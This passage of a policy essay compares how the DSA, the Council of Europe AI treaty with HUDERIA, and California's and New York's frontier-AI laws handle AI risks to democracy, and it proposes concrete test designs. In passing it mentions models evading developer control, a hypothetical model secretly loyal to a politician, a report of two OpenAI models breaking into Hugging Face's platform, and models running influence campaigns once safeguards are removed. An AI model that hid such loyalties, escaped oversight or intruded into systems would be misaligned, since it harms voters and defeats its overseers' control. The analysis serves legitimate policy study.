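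The designation will also let outsiders examine risks that only OpenAI has been able to measure so far. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks or judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites. OpenAI announced in the summer that it would bring advertising in ChatGPT to Europe, and it will have to publish an archive of those adverts. Election observers could use the archive to see who paid to reach voters through ChatGPT, but it would not show them what ChatGPT told those voters in its answers.

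The DSA largely covers ordinary errors that reach an enormous audience through ChatGPT, which are hard to deal with under the AI Act. It does not cover the same model inside a small company's product.

X had already brought another chatbot, Grok, under the DSA by building it into its platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions. Sexualised images of real people prompted the investigation, but the same duty to assess risks applies to a chatbot that misinforms voters on a designated platform.

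### A treaty that puts the duty on states

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Of these laws, it comes closest to a general duty to protect democracy from AI. Article 5 requires each state to take measures that seek to ensure nobody uses AI systems to undermine the "integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes", including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. Each state must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

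The words "seek to ensure" make this a duty of effort. A state that seriously tried to prevent an AI-driven campaign against its courts would have complied even if the campaign succeeded.

The Council of Europe (2024) acknowledges in its explanatory report to the treaty that "democratic institutions and processes" has no agreed definition. It lists eight areas that states may wish to focus on. Most, such as free elections, pluralism, judicial independence and checks on the executive, would be familiar from the Venice Commission's Checklist. The balance of power between national and regional government, and majority rule that respects political minorities, go beyond the Checklist. The list describes the protected interest more fully than anything in the AI Act, although the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The Council also explains that Article 5 leaves existing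 standards on free expression unchanged, including those on political advertising.

The treaty is stricter about governments than about companies. States must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, states must "address risks and impacts", and each state declares whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles or by other appropriate measures. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, connects this difference with the treaty's negotiation within the Council of Europe. The treaty excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. It would therefore probably not cover a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

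The treaty isn't in force yet. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and then a waiting period of more than three months. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed 21 signatories in October 2026. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. None of the EU's 27 countries had signed separately, so the first three member states to ratify will probably have to come from outside the EU, from signatories such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

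When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act. This doesn't create a new duty for model providers, but it might affect how courts interpret their existing duty. Treaties that the EU has concluded bind its institutions, and the Court of Justice interprets EU legislation consistently with them where the wording allows. Once the treaty is in force, someone who favours the broad reading of Article 55 could argue that the EU promised to address risks to democracy from private companies and named the AI Act as the means. The argument would be modest because the promise covers the Act as a whole and concerns AI systems, not models.

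Enforcement of the treaty will be light. Each state must set up an independent oversight body with the necessary powers, expertise and resources, and report to a conference of the parties within two years. If two states disagree about what the treaty requires, they negotiate. A voter or rival political party cannot take a state to court for breaching the treaty, and there are no fines for breaches.

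### How HUDERIA works

States that join the treaty will have to ensure that AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are identified, assessed and reduced. HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for doing this. The Alan Turing Institute prepared the original proposal, and the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted the method in November 2024. Public bodies and companies can use it, but it is voluntary. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA)* (2025) describes the detailed resources for its opening stage as a non-binding instrument.

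If a ministry received 60,000 replies to a public consultation on a planning law and wanted an AI system to summarise them, it would take four steps under HUDERIA.

1. Context-based risk analysis, or COBRA. The ministry collects facts about the system's purpose, its design and the setting in which staff will use it, and works out what could go wrong. It notices that officials will read only the summaries, so an objection that the system drops will never reach them. If this stage reveals only minor risks, the later ones can be brief.
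2. Stakeholder engagement. The ministry finds out who could suffer and asks them. A farmers' association points out that many of its members send handwritten letters, which the software reads badly.
3. Risk and impact assessment. The ministry rates the harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects, how far anyone could undo it and how probable it is. Ignoring 3,000 farmers is easy to correct while the law is still a draft and very hard once it is in force.
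4. Mitigation plan. The best option is to avoid the harm, for instance by having staff read the handwritten letters. Failing that, the ministry should reduce it, then restore what people have lost, perhaps by reopening the consultation. Compensation comes last.

The ministry repeats the exercise when the system or its setting changes, such as when the supplier replaces the underlying model.

HUDERIA is good at connecting a democratic interest with a particular precaution, which a bare duty to protect democracy doesn't do. But it provides no numerical thresholds, so two officials could rate the same harm differently and have no way to settle who was right using the method. It also works best when the assessor knows the setting. The ministry can find the farmers because it knows which law is under discussion, but the company that trained the model doesn't know the consultation exists.

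### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California took almost the opposite approach in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and comply with it.

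A risk is catastrophic only if the model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
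- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that talked 100,000 people out of voting would meet none of these conditions. A secret loyalty that helped a president ignore the courts wouldn't meet them either, unless people died or property was destroyed on a large scale. Even the cost of repeating an annulled election would probably not count, because it is public spending rather than property damage. The list includes some of the lawless conduct that matters for the rule of law, but not forging court documents or bribing officials.

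In return, the definition is easy to understand. A company doesn't need a theory of democracy to know what it must look for, and a California official doesn't have to judge anyone's political speech. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

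A developer's duty to comply with its own framework may matter more than the definition. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute was over a few sentences that OpenAI itself had written, which made it far more manageable than a dispute over the health of public debate.

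OpenAI wrote one framework for both the Code and SB 53. If it broke a commitment on manipulation in that framework, California's attorney general could try to argue that it had failed to comply with its own framework. A court might well answer that SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risks. This uncertainty gives companies a reason to keep such commitments vague.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version closely follows California's definitions, including the threshold of 50 people. Once the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise them, and penalties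 can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also leaves out harm to democratic processes.

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order doesn't displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A president cannot repeal a state statute, and displacing one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

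### Election deepfakes in American courts

More than half of American states have laws on AI and elections, but these mostly regulate the people who publish a deepfake rather than the developers of the model that produced it. Some require a label, and others prohibit deceptive content for a period before the vote.

California's two strictest laws on deceptive election content lasted less than a year. AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly spreading materially deceptive images or recordings of candidates, starting 120 days before an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls sued after making a parody advert that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble also sued.

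In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, suspended most of AB 2839, which he called "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law allowed parody only with a label in letters as large as the biggest text in the video, and in Kohls's case the label would have filled the screen. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both AB 2839 and AB 2655. He ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment because the state could have used less restrictive means, such as correcting falsehoods faster. He also ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii struck down that state's law, which The Babylon Bee had also challenged.

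Minnesota's ban survived an early challenge, mainly for procedural reasons. In January 2025 a judge refused to suspend it because Kohls had not shown that it applied to his labelled parodies, and the other plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue. The judge also excluded a statement by the state's expert on misinformation, who had used ChatGPT to help draft it, because it cited articles that didn't exist.

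Older, narrower rules have sometimes done better. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, so it didn't have to decide whether the message was deceptive political speech. A jury later acquitted him of criminal charges that included voter suppression.

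### The three designs compared

The table leaves out the deepfake laws, since they place no duty on developers to assess risk.

| | DSA | Framework Convention and HUDERIA | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Names elections and public debate, without a threshold | Eight suggested areas and a clear procedure, without a threshold | Exact numbers for deaths, damage and computation |
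| Coverage | Any foreseeable effect, but only from services with at least 45 million EU users | Democracy and the rule of law, with looser rules for companies and none for defence | Damage to democracy only if it comes with mass casualties or destruction |
| Enforceability | Audits and large fines; the Romanian case has taken almost two years | Reports between states; not yet in force | Fines and incident reports; companies must keep to their own frameworks |
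| Danger to free speech | Real, because companies may suppress lawful posts to look careful | Depends on each state's measures | Low, because the listed harms are physical or financial |

An episode from 2024 shows how the DSA can endanger free speech. In August of that year Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, published a letter reminding Elon Musk of X's duties under the law, hours before Musk was due to interview Donald Trump live on the platform. The Commission said afterwards that Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president. Article 34 is so broad that an official can plausibly connect almost any political broadcast with a risk to civic discourse. A duty to publish the error rate of a chatbot's answers about postal voting would leave an official much less room to do this.

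A closed list can include harms to democracy. For example, a legislature could require developers to report, within two days, any incident in which a model gives more than 100,000 people the wrong date or place for voting. That threshold would be arbitrary, but the threshold of 50 deaths is arbitrary too. California and New York chose harms for which numerical thresholds already seemed natural.

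## Are such duties too speculative?

People who call a duty to protect democracy "speculative" may mean any of four things:

- nobody has proved the harm;
- the duty is too vague to obey;
- harm to democracy is a political question, which neither a company nor a regulator should answer;
- the duty draws effort away from dangers that researchers understand better.

A duty can fail on one of these grounds but not the others. For example, a ban on chatbots that insult politicians would be fairly clear but would still police opinion.

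Critics of the EU's Code of Practice have raised all four objections, though rarely about democracy alone, and some opposed the Code on other grounds. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reports that the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing adoption of the Code as then drafted. The letter called the Code "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. A duty can be burdensome even if the danger is certain, so that complaint has to be judged separately.

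### Has anyone proved the harm?

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank on data and technology policy, argued for waiting until harms appear. In its *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation* (2024), it supported research into possible future risks but wanted companies' duties to focus on "known and observed risks". It didn't specify whether these include threats to democracy.

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, criticises the first draft of the Code for focusing on "remote and speculative risks" (*EU AI Act*, 2024). It objects to the entry on large-scale persuasion because persuasion depends too much on context to evaluate in the model alone. Its comment on the third draft (*EU AI Act*, 2025) adds that there is "no convincing evidence" that the performance of the best models plays a major role in problems such as misinformation on platforms.

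Researchers have since measured in large randomised experiments how far particular models shift opinions, which undermines the point about evaluation. The point about performance has held up better, because larger models turned out to be only slightly more persuasive than smaller ones, and nobody has shown that AI persuasion decided a national election.

The Act doesn't require proof of past harm. Its definition of systemic risk covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, and it defines risk partly by probability. A sensible way to tell a foreseeable harm from a merely imaginable one is to look for evidence at each step between the model and the harm. For a covert persuasion campaign, there is evidence that models change opinions in conversation, that people linked to governments use them for propaganda, and that some elections are very close. The evidence is weakest on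 whether such a campaign could reach enough voters. By contrast, chatbots could make people give up voting within a generation, but there is hardly any evidence for the steps that would lead to that.

Supporters of early action can also cite the precautionary principle, under which EU authorities may act against a serious risk before scientists are certain about it. The principle comes from environmental law, and EU courts also apply it to public health. In 2002 the drug company Pfizer lost a challenge to an EU ban on using one of its antibiotics in animal feed. The EU had imposed the ban because resistance to the drug might spread to humans. The court upheld the ban even though the science was incomplete, but it ruled that a precautionary measure needs some evidence and cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk.

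A recital in the Code's safety chapter, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that no one can yet fully assess with the available data. It concludes only that signatories should take account of how quickly people are adopting models and how quickly research is advancing when they identify risks. For example, if a chatbot's European audience doubled last year, its provider should consider the audience it will probably have at the next election. The recital does not require a company to withhold a model whenever it can't rule out harm, and another recital requires measures to be proportionate to the risk.

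A stronger version of the principle would be hard to apply, because withholding a model also has uncertain effects. Voters might lose an easy way to compare party manifestos, for example, and nobody knows how much that would matter. Precaution is a good reason to investigate a possible harm, but a much weaker reason to act as though it were established.

### Is the duty too vague to obey?

Under the EU principle of legal certainty, people must be able to work out what a rule requires of them, especially if breaking it can lead to a fine. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, appealed to this principle when he said that the Code introduces "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). In *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), ten trade associations warned that the draft risked creating legal uncertainty and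 deterring companies from signing, but their examples were outside assessors, reporting requirements and copyright, not elections. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, addressed the assessment duties more directly. It saw the final Code as a chance to create legal certainty, but thought these duties were very extensive and vaguely worded.

Carey develops the objection most fully. He calls the Act's thresholds "empty" because no one can tell from them which risks the law is meant to prevent. He also thinks that the moving threshold for high-impact capabilities gives companies little guidance in advance. Even so, he considers regulation of these models essential.

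People who want stricter duties agree that the wording is vague. The European Partnership for Democracy complains that the Code's language on democratic processes "lacks actionable clarity". Some of the Act's negotiators also objected to the third draft on grounds of legal certainty, because it narrowed a duty that lawmakers had already agreed on.

Vague wording can also help the companies that a rule is supposed to restrain. Hugging Face objected that the third draft let developers decide what "harmful" and "manipulation" mean, though their commercial interests may conflict with the public's. It also argued that nobody can prove they have been diligent without a scientific consensus on these risks. A rich company can still produce a long report that loosely addresses the subject, but a small developer that relies on shared, published methods has none to use.

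The usual reply is that open standards are common in law, and that guidance and court cases gradually make them more precise. EU competition law has prohibited the "abuse" of a dominant position since 1958, and a company that breaks this rule can now be fined up to 10% of its turnover. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager challenged his conviction for selling vitamin C and other products that only pharmacies could sell. He told the European Court of Human Rights that the legal definition of a medicine was too unclear. The court disagreed, partly because someone running a business could be expected to take legal advice. The same is surely true of a company that trains the world's most advanced models. Article 101 of the AI Act gives providers further protection, since the Commission can fine them only for intentional or negligent breaches.

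This reply is only partly convincing for risks to democracy. Cantoni's lawyer could have read earlier judgments about similar products, but there are no judgments yet on what Article 55 requires for elections. Such judgments may take a long time, since the Commission's TikTok case was still open after almost two years. Competition cases also often begin with a complaint from a rival that has lost money, whereas damage to public debate has no obvious complainant.

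Some of Article 55 is already clear enough to enforce. A provider knows whether it has tested its model, kept the results and considered how people might misuse the model, so the Commission could fairly fine a provider that had done none of this. It would be much harder to justify fining a provider that had done the work carefully and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable, because neither the Act nor the Code sets an acceptable level of risk.

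Microsoft proposed making the assessment of manipulation optional. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to the German economics ministry in April 2025, Microsoft argued that harmful manipulation depends on context and is therefore "especially difficult to measure at the model level". Several model providers had used almost the same words about large-scale discrimination two months earlier, in the joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which Google sent to a different German ministry. At the time, they considered the draft's revised entry on manipulation an improvement. The third draft then dropped discrimination from the compulsory list.

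The argument that such duties are too speculative would also count against testing models for hacking ability, because the harm from that ability depends on who uses the model and which tools they connect to it. Companies test for it anyway, and they can test for persuasion too.

### Who decides what harms democracy?

People disagree about whether postal voting for everyone strengthens democracy by making voting easier or weakens it because nobody can check whether a voter filled in the ballot freely. If a provider had to reduce "harm to democracy" in its model's answers about postal voting, it would have to take a side, and its choice would affect millions of conversations.

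CDT Europe raised this problem in December 2024, although it generally wants stronger duties on providers. It pointed out that every political campaign tries to persuade people, and that what people consider harmful disinformation often depends on their ideology. A company looking for falsehoods might therefore suppress legitimate speech. American judges have struck down laws on election deepfakes partly because of similar concerns about free expression.

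MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* questions whether a provider should judge threats to public security or society as a whole. It cites Romania, where the constitutional court's annulment of the presidential election provoked a backlash. If the court's decision could not settle whether the vote had been fair, a technology company's opinion would carry even less authority.

A duty could avoid much of this problem by protecting democratic procedures instead of particular outcomes. People who disagree about taxes or immigration can still agree that all eligible voters should be able to vote and that officials should count the votes honestly. Whether this works depends on the duty.

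Such a duty works best for voting information. The legal deadline for a postal ballot is the same for supporters of every party, so a provider can correct a wrong date without taking a political position. A deadline that a court might change next week is a harder case, but the model can give the rule in force and mention the dispute.

Analysing behaviour rather than content also works fairly well for detecting covert campaigns. If one customer runs 300 invented residents, the provider can notice the pattern without judging their opinions, and the same check would catch campaigns for and against a new motorway. CDT Europe recommended measures of this kind, but they still affect privacy. The providers' *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* objected to logging how people use models inside other companies' products, partly because developers often can't access business customers' data.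 A rule should also leave room for real people who write anonymously, since some of them have good reason to fear their government.

Equal treatment of parties is harder to test. Suppose a tester asks a model for 100 campaign letters for each of two parties, and it refuses 5 requests from one party and 30 from the other. The difference could reflect bias, or it could reflect the same rule applied to both parties if the second party's requests contain more false claims. Changing only the party's name in each request would reveal a preference for one party, but it wouldn't settle arguments over which of the parties' real claims are false.

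Providers could not be held to a threshold for trust or the quality of public debate without someone making a political judgement. Trust in newspapers, for example, might fall because chatbots spread lies about them or because chatbots help readers find their mistakes. To set an acceptable level of trust, a regulator would have to decide how much trust newspapers deserve. CDT Europe called "loss of trust in media" fuzzily defined, whereas the European Partnership for Democracy wants public trust included in a new risk category. Trust would still be a good subject for research.

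The rules on who can vote and how votes become seats help some parties more than others, so procedures are not completely neutral either. But parliaments and courts have already made those choices. A provider applies a public decision when it gives voters the legal deadline, but makes a political decision of its own when it removes lawful arguments because it considers them divisive.

### Does the duty draw effort from worse dangers?

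A company has a limited number of people who can test models well. If they spend a month studying how a chatbot influences voters, they can't spend that month checking whether it can hack into a power station.

Microsoft warned in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* (2025) that redundant requirements "risk diverting safety resources". Its main example was a report every six months, which it thought would take engineers and researchers away from safety work. This is a good argument for less paperwork, but it doesn't show that tests for manipulation weaken defences against hackers, and Microsoft didn't claim that they do.

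Hugging Face argued that the Code's priorities were wrong. It feared that work on speculative risks would leave too few resources for better-documented ones. It considered the risk from biological and similar weapons remote, but it wanted companies to take other dangers more seriously, including failures of critical services caused by faulty AI-written code and discrimination that builds up across several uses of the same model.

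CDT Europe also thought the first draft listed the risks in the wrong order. The draft listed cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction first, although CDT saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to those risks. It listed discrimination last, despite extensive research on bias in existing models. CDT wanted the list to run from the least speculative risk to the most speculative, or to state that the order was random. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues likewise insisted in March 2025 that harms to human rights were "not theoretical". Their main examples were discrimination, images of sexual abuse and invasions of privacy, so their argument gives only limited support to a duty on elections. CDT even put loss of trust caused by mass disinformation among the poorly evidenced risks.

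Others rank the dangers in the opposite order. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter focus on frontier risks, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion but kept tracking biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Later events have undermined several of these judgements. In March 2025 Hugging Face described loss of control as closer to "a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible danger. Sixteen months later, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's own platform. The evidence on persuasion also became much stronger in that period. Whether a risk is speculative depends on what researchers know at the time, so the label can justify giving a risk less attention for now but not dropping it for good.

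### One standard for weapons and elections

Comparing risks fairly means asking the same four questions about each one: how much the model adds to what people can already do, how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what drawbacks the proposed precaution would have, including the useful things people could no longer do with the model.

By this standard, a provider can't refuse to test for manipulation until someone proves that an election was manipulated. Developers aren't expected to wait for a biological attack before testing whether their models help people make biological weapons. Laboratory evidence of a dangerous ability is enough to justify that test, and the persuasion experiments provide the same kind of evidence.

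Supporters of duties concerning democracy also have to accept the rest of the comparison, including that a model no more persuasive than those anyone can download is a low priority. Risks from weapons will also often deserve priority because deaths are irreversible, while voters can usually remove a bad government at the next election. The exception is harm that prevents voters from doing so, such as a model helping a government stop holding free elections.

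The cost of a precaution determines how probable a harm must be before the precaution is worthwhile:

break-even probability = cost of the precaution ÷ (damage × share of the risk removed)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a covert campaign could decide a national election, and society would pay €5 billion to avoid this. For €2 million, a provider can test its model and make small corrections, which removes 10% of the risk. For €100 million, it can vet customers who want to send political messages in bulk, which removes 30%. Or it can withhold the model for a year, which costs the company and its users €3 billion and removes only half the risk, because the campaign may switch to another model. The last column covers a case in which the winner then abolishes free elections, and assumes damage of €100 billion.

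| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability, €5 billion damage | Break-even probability, €100 billion damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and correct | €2 million | 10% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| Vet bulk customers | €100 million | 30% | 6.7% | 0.33% |
| Withhold for a year | €3 billion | 50% | None: costs more than it saves | 6% |

If such a campaign would cause €5 billion of damage, the test is worthwhile when the chance of a campaign is above 1 in 250. Withholding the model isn't worthwhile even if the campaign is certain, because withholding would cost €3 billion and prevent an expected €2.5 billion of damage.

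People will disagree about the value of a fair election, and some will object to pricing it at all, but the comparison between the precautions doesn't depend on that price. Withholding a model costs 1,500 times as much as testing it and removes five times as much of the risk, so the probability of harm needed to justify withholding is always 300 times higher. Other assumptions about costs and benefits would change that ratio, but testing would still need far less evidence than withholding unless testing was almost useless.

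The calculation depends on the company making corrections after a test. If it ignored the result, the €2 million could be almost entirely wasted. That sum is small for OpenAI but large for a developer with twenty employees. Hugging Face suggested that independent researchers do more of the work together, using information from developers, which would spread the cost. The final Code allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simpler ways where this is proportionate.

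### The duties that survive

The objections defeat a general duty to prevent harm to democracy, with a fine whenever harm occurs, because a company could not know in advance how to comply. They also defeat duties to suppress lawful political claims or to keep public trust above a set level, since both would put a company or an official in charge of political judgements. On current evidence, they also defeat a duty to withhold a model because someone might use it to influence an ordinary election.

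Doubts about the evidence of harm do not defeat duties to test a model's answers about voting, measure how strongly it persuades people, check whether it treats parties alike and look for one customer posing as many people. These duties are fairly cheap to meet and don't require a view on who should win an election. The tests would also produce some of the evidence that critics say is missing. Providers hold much of the relevant data, so a rule that required proof of harm before any testing could leave the harm unproven indefinitely. Whether Article 55 already requires all these tests depends on how one reads the definition of systemic risk.

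Vetting customers falls between these two groups, and a provider would need test results to know whether the cost was justified.

Even a duty to withhold a model withstands all four objections when an audit finds that the model is secretly loyal to a particular politician. The provider should not release the model until it has removed the loyalty. The damage could be permanent. The rule is clear and treats all parties alike, and users would lose little by waiting for a version without the loyalty.

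## What guidance would developers need?

Lawmakers expected codes of practice to include performance indicators where appropriate, but the Code's drafters left them out. The third draft contained none, and Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes the drafters' warning not to expect any in the final version. Signatories therefore write their own tests and limits for manipulation, and they may have neither for models that give wrong polling dates.

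Testing for biological risks has the same problem. Developers have done it for years, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds the results hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between providers. Guidance on elections would have to set all three and also specify what the provider is supposed to protect.

### From a value to an instruction

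Turning "protect democracy" into something an engineer can do takes about eight steps. Wrong answers about how to vote are the easiest case. All the numbers here are invented.

1. Name the protected function. "Democracy" is too broad, and so is "elections". The function here is that every eligible voter can cast a valid ballot.
2. Write a scenario. Nine days before a regional election, a woman who has just moved house asks a chatbot, in Turkish, how long she has to register at her new address. The deadline is tomorrow, but the chatbot says next week.
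3. Find the model property that matters. Here it is the rate of harmful answers, meaning answers that would cost voters their vote if they followed them. Getting the name of a form slightly wrong doesn't count if the voter can still find the form.
4. Choose a test. For each country, and each language widely spoken there, the provider asks 300 different questions in five wordings each. It compares the answers with a key from the electoral authority, and a question fails if any wording draws a harmful answer.
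5. Set a threshold. The provider must show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 question in 100 fails. At least 95 in 100 must draw a correct answer or a link to the right official page.
6. Choose a measure. The model searches the authority's website before it answers. If search is switched off, it gives the link and no date.
7. State what remains. If people ask 2 million such questions and 1% of the answers are harmful, 20,000 answers could still cost someone a vote. The provider doesn't know how many of those people will check.
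8. Report it. A month before the vote, the provider publishes the error rates by country and language, and warns companies that build on the model about the weak spots.

An official with the same answer key could repeat this test in an afternoon. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test that already covers part of it. The company asked its models more than 200 questions about the American midterms, each in three variations, and checked whether the models searched the web. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. This tests the measure in step 6 but not the property in step 3, since a model can find the right page and misread it. Anthropic's chatbot also shows a banner that directs American voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. A town that builds its own assistant on Claude would have to add a similar feature.

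The confidence requirement is strict. Even if a model passes every question in a test of unrelated questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of questions. With 300 questions that is 1%, so a provider would have to pass all 300 to meet a 1% limit. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 questions, and it would be hard to write that many different questions about voting in Luxembourg.

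The method fails when the official answer is wrong or out of date. If a court moves a deadline on Friday evening and the authority updates its site on Monday, the model will give the old date all weekend. The 1% figure is also a choice that testing can't justify. Otherwise, this duty is nearly complete. The main remaining obstacle is legal, because a provider that reads Article 55 narrowly can decline to run the test.

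### Covert political messaging at scale

The protected function here is people's ability, in a public debate, to tell whether they are hearing from real members of the public. The firm with 300 invented residents can serve as the scenario. The relevant properties of the model are how much of such a campaign it could run with its safeguards removed and how often it helps with them in place.

Anthropic gave its models 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones, and the models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, the figure fell to 90% for Sonnet 4.6 and 94% for Opus 4.7. The company also tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Without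 safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic thinks the models would still need substantial human direction.

A score of 94% gives limited reassurance because a firm that fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, a firm would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Guidance should therefore recommend reporting results after repeated attempts as well as the average for a single attempt.

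The test also has to count deception about who is speaking. Google DeepMind distinguishes beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses. A fake resident who complains truthfully about queues at a polling station uses facts and may not exploit any weakness, so a tester who examined only the arguments could miss the deception.

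A threshold might have two parts, again with invented numbers. First, without safeguards, the model's completion rate on the campaign tasks may be at most 10 percentage points higher than that of the best downloadable model. Second, when an auditor runs 20 decoy campaigns through the provider's service, the provider must find at least 18 within a week. This tests the provider's monitoring, and counting the decoys found requires no opinion about politics. The threshold would not address campaigns run on downloaded models, or those a firm splits between five providers so that each sees only 60 residents. During an election period, the provider would report any real campaign it finds to the AI Office and the affected platforms within two days.

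The threshold is the weakest part of the case. Nobody can convert "half the tasks" into votes or into damage to a debate, so the 10 points are a precaution about a capability, not a measure of harm. The monitoring can also confuse legitimate activity with misuse. A party's head office may write posts for 300 local candidates who all publish under their own names, and in the provider's logs this looks much like the firm's activity. The provider can ask the party for a list of candidates, but it can't reasonably ask a group of dissidents for a similar list of names.

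### Officials who want to get round the law

In an imaginary country, emergency powers lapse after 30 days unless parliament extends them. On day 29, the government doesn't have the votes to extend them. An adviser asks a model to draft a declaration of a second emergency, on slightly different grounds, to begin on day 31.

The protected function is easy to name: the executive stays within limits that parliament and the courts can enforce. The model property, "willingness to help officials evade legal limits", is harder to measure than it sounds, because government lawyers are paid to find out how far the law lets a minister go. An official whose request cites a second flood may be describing a real one, and an opposition politician could send the same request to learn what the government might try next.

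A tester can check how a model handles the clear cases. She could write 100 requests to ignore a final judgment, backdate a decree or destroy files that a parliamentary inquiry has asked for, and pair each with a similar but lawful request, such as appealing against the judgment or destroying files whose retention period has ended. To pass, the model might have to decline 99 of the first group and help with 95 of the second. Cases that constitutional courts have decided would supply more material.

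Suppose she then shows 200 doubtful requests to five constitutional lawyers, and they all agree on only 80. She has no agreed answers for the other 120, so she can't measure an error rate or set a threshold for them. In another country, the lawyers would agree on a different set of requests.

The available measures are weak too. Making the model wait for a named official's signature leaves a record but doesn't stop a minister who is happy to sign. Reporting real cases would be worse, because the provider would have to tell the Commission, on suspicion, about confidential legal advice to a national government. Few governments would buy a model on those terms. Public authorities under a hostile government would have the most to fear from such reports, even though they would also need them most. So the provider could report its test results on the clear cases and little else. Most of the danger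 is in the doubtful cases, where leaders who dismantle a democracy tend to work.

### What others have proposed

The European Partnership for Democracy proposes a category for civic discourse and elections, borrowed from the DSA. It also wants to add the hacking of voter databases to the Code's entry on cyber offence. Its list of threats is more concrete than the Code's and includes forged election records and governments that use models without disclosing how they reach decisions. Its remedies include preferring verified, nonpartisan sources and giving election authorities detection tools.

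The Code already gives harm to democratic processes as an example in its general list of risk types, although ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) claims that the Code mentions it only under manipulation. A new category would therefore change little unless it were added to the four specified risks, which signatories can't exclude.

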